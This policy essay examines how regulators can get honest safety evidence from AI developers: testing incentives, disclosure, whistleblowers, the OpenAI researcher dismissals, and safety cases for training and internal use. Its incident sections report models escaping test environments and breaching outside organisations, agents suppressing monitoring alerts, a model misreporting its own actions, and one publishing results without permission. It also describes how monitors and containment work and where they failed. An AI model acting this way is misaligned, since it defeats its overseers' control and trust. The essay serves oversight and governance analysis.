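The company therefore profits on average from submitting the product if its chance of passing is above 1%. Many scientists accept a 5% chance of a false positive, and at that rate each worthless product would bring an average profit of $40 million. If the regulator demanded two independent tests, a worthless product would have a 0.25% chance of passing both. The company would pay $20 million for an average return of $2.5 million, so it would do better to abandon the product.

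*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) extends this reasoning to regulators that can do more than approve or reject a product. The regulator can let a company earn more as its evidence gets stronger, as long as a worthless product would not earn back the cost of the test on average. For example, if a limited release is worth $100 million, companies would submit worthless products to the same $10 million test only if those products had more than a 10% chance of passing.

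Tetenov's argument works best when testing costs a lot and happens after the company has formed a view of its product. In AI, most of the spending comes earlier, during training. Suppose a developer can train a model for $1 billion and test it for $10 million, and release is worth $2 billion. Before training, the project is worthwhile only if the chance of passing is above 50.5%. After training, the $1 billion is gone whether or not the model is released, so the test is worthwhile if the chance of passing is above 0.5%.

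A strict test could discourage a risky project if the developer knew about the test before training. If the test were announced after training, it would hardly affect the decision to submit the model. Developers also have more reason to submit dangerous models when audits cost less. For example, if a basic audit costs $600,000 and release is worth $1 billion, a dangerous model is worth submitting if its chance of passing is above 0.06%.

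A dangerous model also differs from a worthless drug because it may be an excellent product. For example, a model that can find software flaws is useful to both security teams and criminals. The danger may therefore not reduce what the developer expects to earn, and the developer may most want to release its most dangerous model.

Requiring a deposit that a developer loses if its model fails could restore the incentive. With a $50 million deposit, a $10 million test and a release worth $1 billion, the developer would submit only if the chance of passing exceeded about 5.7%. But a small company might not be able to afford the deposit, and the developer of a safe model could lose it through bad luck. Regulators would also have to limit repeat attempts, or a developer could keep trying until a dangerous model passed by luck.

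Developers' incentives don't remove the need for a good test. The threat of failure deters a developer that knows its model is dangerous, but one that wrongly believes its model is safe will still submit it.

### Good reasons to withhold

Disclosure also has drawbacks for an honest developer, which further weakens Grossman and Milgrom's argument. If even safe developers have reasons to keep quiet, readers can't infer much from silence.

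The most obvious reason for developers not to disclose is to protect trade secrets. A description of how a company trained a model could save a competitor months of work. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, describes an agreement that gives METR's staff "employee-like access" at Anthropic. Anthropic's employees are meant to share information with METR, but not the internal designs of its models, known as architectures, because the company considers the risk of a leak too high. Yet an architecture can matter for safety, since some designs make a model's reasoning harder to read.

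Security is another reason to withhold details. An exact account of how testers got past a safeguard may help attackers, at least until the developer fixes the fault. Published test questions can also end up in later models' training data.

SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents for these reasons. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act does not require them to provide that version on request, so officials who doubt a redaction may need a subpoena.

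### When an honest finding ends up in court

A developer may also worry that its opponents will use its own findings against it. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office against OpenAI, cites the company's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's published finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

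OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude that these disclosures strengthened the case against it. But the state also accuses the company of thwarting its investigation, which included a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory faces. No court had ruled on the allegations when International Business Times UK reported on them.

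Internal safety warnings can also expose a developer to legal claims that it would not face if it had never looked for the risks. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings and concealing serious risks of ChatGPT, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation.

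This can discourage testing. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of revealing a serious fault, and the company expects a written record of the fault to add $200 million to what it would pay in court. The test then has an expected legal cost of $20 million. The company would still run it if finding the fault early saved more than that, for instance by preventing an accident. But it might skip tests whose results it could do little about, even though a regulator would want to know those results too.

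Laws can counter this by making tests compulsory and treating a failure to look for dangers as a fault in itself. This works for familiar tests, but it is much harder to require a company to investigate a danger that only its own researchers have noticed.

### Confidential filing and safe harbours

Confidential filing lets a developer give a regulator information it would not publish. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to show companies' summaries of risk from internal deployment only to staff who need them. The summaries, along with incident reports and employees' reports, are exempt from the state's public records law. According to PolicyRisk, New York will also keep reports to its AI office confidential.

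When disclosures to regulators are confidential, outsiders can't help officials find errors in them. Confidentiality also removes most of the threat to a company's reputation. From 2027 California will publish yearly totals of the critical incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The totals may reveal a trend, but customers could not use them to avoid a careless developer.

A report filed confidentially can still end up in a legal dispute, because the Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to appropriate state agencies. Some developers will therefore want a safe harbour, a legal promise that a company will not face certain penalties if it meets set conditions, such as reporting a fault within a few days.

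A safe harbour is worth only as much as the penalty it removes. If a company has a 20% chance of detection and faces a $600 million fine, hiding the fault has an expected cost of $120 million, so an offer to reduce the fine to $50 million for prompt disclosure is attractive. With California's $1 million fine, the expected cost is only $200,000, so even a complete amnesty would hardly change the decision. A state that wants companies to confess has to penalise concealment seriously as well as offer leniency.

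Companies might treat a safe harbour as permission to release a model carelessly, report the first accident and keep the profits. A narrower safe harbour would stop prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It would also exclude repeated faults and require the developer to fix the problem. However, cautious lawyers would find narrower protection less reassuring.

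### What whistleblowers can add

Employees can considerably raise the chance of detection, because they can tell a regulator about a missing test or a false statement that no reviewer would find in the documents. Suppose ten employees know that their company has misreported a result, and each has an independent 3% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does so is about 26%, which is high enough for the maximum European fine to deter the hypothetical developer. If fear of dismissal reduced each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to about 10%, and the fine would no longer deter the developer.

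SB 53 protects employees who report concerns if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents and they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

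The protection covers disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, although a contractor who runs tests may know as much as an employee. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

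The employee has to show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This helps employees because employers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for speaking up. Judges can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence.

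Whistleblower laws also have drawbacks. An employee may misunderstand a result or reveal a real trade secret, and a company that fears reports may let fewer people see its bad results. Cutting the number who know from ten to three would reduce the chance of a report from 26% to about 9%.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also helped investigate the attack.

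The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR analyse the logs of the attack. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to disappear.

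The two sides explain what followed differently.

| | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Safety concerns and contact with outside evaluators; the stated reasons were a pretext | Repeated violations of clear policies on sensitive information |
| Contact with outsiders | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and none of them leaked secrets | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
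| Signal | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | The company had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove it, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported this at once | The access itself was not the problem |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him only verbally and without details (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). He believes the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

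OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the letter that the industry must preserve its ability to monitor frontier models. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify what information the researchers mishandled.

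Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and the researchers' accounts confirm the Signal chats and the opened email. But the company has not published evidence of a leak, and an employer could make the same general accusation against a whistleblower. OpenAI may also have had more than one motive.

SB 53 might cover only part of the dispute. The three probably count as covered employees. Balesni says he discussed his concerns about future model designs with a board member and a senior executive, and the law could protect that discussion if he had reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger. It would not protect messages to Greenblatt or METR in the same way, though outside evaluators may be best able to judge a technical warning.

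The dismissals may make OpenAI's remaining staff more cautious, whatever the company's reasons were. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. OpenAI says many of its researchers work with such organisations productively, but an employee who doesn't know which conversation led to a dismissal may well avoid them all.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

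Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for contact between staff and auditors. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which names the subjects employees must not discuss, is one way to do this. A regulator could also require developers to put such rules in writing, approve a secure channel for the conversations, and give written reasons before punishing someone for using it. A company could still protect its designs, but it would have to identify the rule an employee had broken.

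## Does review before release come too late?

Most deadlines AI developers face fall on or near the day a model is released. By then the developer has trained the model, tested it and often used it inside the company for months. In 2026, models at several companies got into outside systems during those earlier stages.

### Incidents during training and testing

In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity testing. It was trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had escaped from tests and breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traced these breaches to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Meta has revealed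 a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

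A submission due at release could not have prevented these incidents, because none of them depended on the model being on sale. At most, a regulator reading about an earlier model might have asked how the company contained its tests. California's summaries of risk from internal deployment address the problem more directly, but companies can start a training run without submitting one first.

A safety case submitted at release time can still keep a faulty model from customers. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to continue without asking the user's permission. The decision was OpenAI's own, but if the company had gone ahead with the release, a regulator with the test results would have had good grounds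 to object.

An earlier review would not catch everything either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When employees began using it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

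OpenAI concludes that limited, monitored use should come before wide use. That is sensible, but it means learning from failures that have already happened. In one case the model published research results without permission. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other people had already built on them.

### Would an earlier review have stopped the Hugging Face attack?

Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company considered these the riskiest uses and did not monitor all other runs in which a model had tools. A reviewer who had asked for a list of unmonitored runs could have found that gap before July.

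OpenAI later replayed the recorded attack with its expanded monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original attack. This suggests that earlier review could have helped if it had led OpenAI to install such monitoring. But the replay was an easy test, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened in July.

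The September incident was a harder case. Monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later, but the model had already reached the internet. In August, OpenAI had written that it designed its new controls so that no single compromised component could open a way out. A reviewer might reasonably have accepted that at the time, but a configuration error later let a model through.

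### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Models often have access to tools and a computer during this training, so they can do damage long before anyone decides whether to release them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* divides its guidelines into three groups: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents (when a model acts against its developer's intentions).

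The technical safeguards cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would look for tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it. Developers would also have their own models attack the containment to find gaps, and would keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

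*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes the other two groups more fully. Under the operational guidelines, someone other than the safety case's author looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

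After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. The company would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ended. Under that rule, OpenAI would have found it hard to justify taking 29 days to email Services Australia.

The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. It also requires more than the Nimrod's independent adviser delivered, because the training team must reply to specific objections. But only managers hold vetoes, and their company wants the run to continue. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This is a good idea because a blocked attempt reveals as much about the model as a successful one.

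He doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI similarly calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

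### From training to internal use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the later stages too. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it goes to customers. Models have no live internet access during frontier training. Once employees start using a model, they can connect it to the internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, so the company relies less on containment and more on monitoring and the model's alignment.

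OpenAI is less definite about who checks these reviews, saying that its Safety Advisory Group "may" look at them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and European law in mind, covers externally deployed models but only some cases of internal deployment. An official who relied on that framework would therefore learn less about internal use than OpenAI's newer process could show.

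Outsiders have begun to check some of this work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess models during training and internal use. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company examining four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers;
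- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- no model has attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These could serve as the sub-claims of a safety case for internal deployment. Apollo can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised.

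At the start of December, OpenAI proposed that every company should prove its safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate this during training, so a review could start before the model is finished. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, so regulators would need a measure they could check. They would also need the kind of power over training that the British committee wants, because OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

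Less is publicly known about how other developers decide when a model may move from one stage to the next. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents. A delay allows time for safety work but, unlike a safety case, does not specify what the company must show before training can start.

### When a safety case goes out of date

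A submission that is accurate at release can also be wrong a few months later. The developer may train the model further or connect it to new tools. Attackers may find a way round a safeguard, or a product aimed at office workers may become popular with chemists. Boeing's briefing on the 737 MAX similarly went out of date when the company changed the design.

The simplest protection is an expiry date. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training that uses about 10% of the original computation. Once the model passes those limits, the developer must prepare a new case. The computation limit is easy to check, but the one-year limit relies on a guess about how fast people will find better ways to use the model, and a new tool could bring a year's expected improvement in the first week.

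A developer reviews a living or "dynamic" safety case when set conditions are met, rather than on fixed dates. It turns each important assumption into something it can monitor and decides in advance which result will trigger a review. After the review, it either withdraws the affected claims or reissues them with a date and a record of the old wording. For example, Clymer and colleagues' argument about misuse assumes that the developer can fix a failing safeguard within about a month. A developer could track its repair times, and if one repair took six weeks, it would have to recalculate the risk or restrict the model.

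The EU's Code of Practice already requires an update when a developer deliberately changes a model. That requirement does not apply when a method of defeating a safeguard spreads among users, because the developer has changed nothing. The next six-monthly update could then come far too late.

Even with a dynamic safety case, a developer can monitor only the assumptions it has written down, and only where it can see what happens. It can count suspicious requests on its own servers, but it can't see what a user does in a laboratory afterwards. It may also be tempted to loosen a trigger that keeps interrupting business, so the regulator should be told about changes to the triggers as well as to the claims.

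### A new tool for the biology model

Suppose the developer in the biological weapons example ran a much larger trial than Hong and colleagues did, and the regulator accepted all five sub-claims. Three months after release, the developer plans to give users a kind of help that trial participants didn't have, by letting the model watch through a user's phone camera and comment as the user works.

| Sub-claim | With live video |
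|---|---|
| Every realistic route to a weapon runs through hands-on laboratory work | Still true |
| The trial's tasks are fair stand-ins for that work | Still true |
| Novices with the model did not do materially better | Still an accurate result for the version tested |
| The trial drew out what that version could do | Still true |
| The result will hold for as long as the release lasts | No longer supported, because the forecast of added tools did not include live video |

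Four of the five sub-claims still hold, but the top claim needs all five. The developer reviews the case whenever a new feature would give the model a kind of input or output missing from the trial, so the review starts before launch. Repeating the trial would take at least eight weeks. The developer instead decides to launch the feature but block it for laboratory work. It also reissues the fifth sub-claim in a narrower form, that the result holds as long as users cannot get live video help in a laboratory.

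That claim needs its own evidence. Suppose testers try 300 times to get laboratory help through the camera and the block stops every attempt. The block's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence, and a determined user could try hundreds of times. The developer would therefore have to limit repeated attempts or close the accounts of people who make them, and monitor whether the block kept working. The regulator could concentrate on this new argument without reviewing the whole trial again.

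If another company built the camera feature on top of the model, the developer might learn about it only from a change in the requests it received. The developer's contracts would have to require customers to report such features, or the trigger would come too late.

### Releases that nobody can take back

All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the company can switch off a tool, restrict access or withdraw the model. These steps can't undo earlier harm, but they limit how long a mistake lasts.

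Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. The developer can release a safer version or stop offering the old one for download, but it can't make people delete their copies. Reviewers of a dynamic safety case could therefore discover that an assumption had failed and have no way to restore it. The same is true of a hosted model if someone steals its weights. The dynamic safety case would still help the developer decide about its next model.

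A safety case for an open release therefore has to support a stronger claim. It should assume that users will remove the safeguards, train the model further and connect it to tools that do not exist yet. The limits in Buhl and colleagues' sketch would not work, because nobody would have to prepare a new case if a user exceeded them. In the camera example, someone could add live video to an open model without telling anyone, and the developer could not block laboratory work.

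A developer can reduce this risk by offering the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights months later, after it has seen how people use the model. The delay postpones the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers study a model closely and let small companies use it without depending on the developer. Hosted use is also imperfect evidence, since people who intend harm may wait for the copy that nobody can monitor. For an open release, the decision before publication is the last one a regulator can enforce, so it deserves the most thorough review.

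### The cost of reviewing earlier and more often

Developers object that repeated review would be slow and expensive. OpenAI writes that its stricter research environments brought "great cost and delays", and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation models use in the monitored runs. The estimate covers only those runs, so eWeek overstates it by treating it as a fifth of a whole computing cluster. The expense is still large, and a small developer would find it harder to bear.

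Regulators would need more staff too. In the earlier staffing example, checking 45 claims in each of 40 reports took nine reviewers. Four full reviews, held before training, before internal use, at release and once afterwards, would take 36 reviewers.

Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". A regulator could also match its effort to the risk. If it did a full review only at release, and checked five new or decisive claims at each of the other three points, 12 people would be enough.

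But OpenAI matched its monitoring to risk before July, and had to widen it after the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could rely less on a developer's judgement by basing the depth of review on facts it can check, such as whether a model can run code or has any internet connection, and whether the developer plans to publish the weights.

One review of a company's containment and monitoring could cover many training runs, as with audits of its general practices. For each run, officials would only need to check that the developer was using the approved systems and that the model was not much more capable than those the systems were designed to contain. The review would add some delay, but the September incident also caused delay by halting work on OpenAI's most capable models for 11 days.
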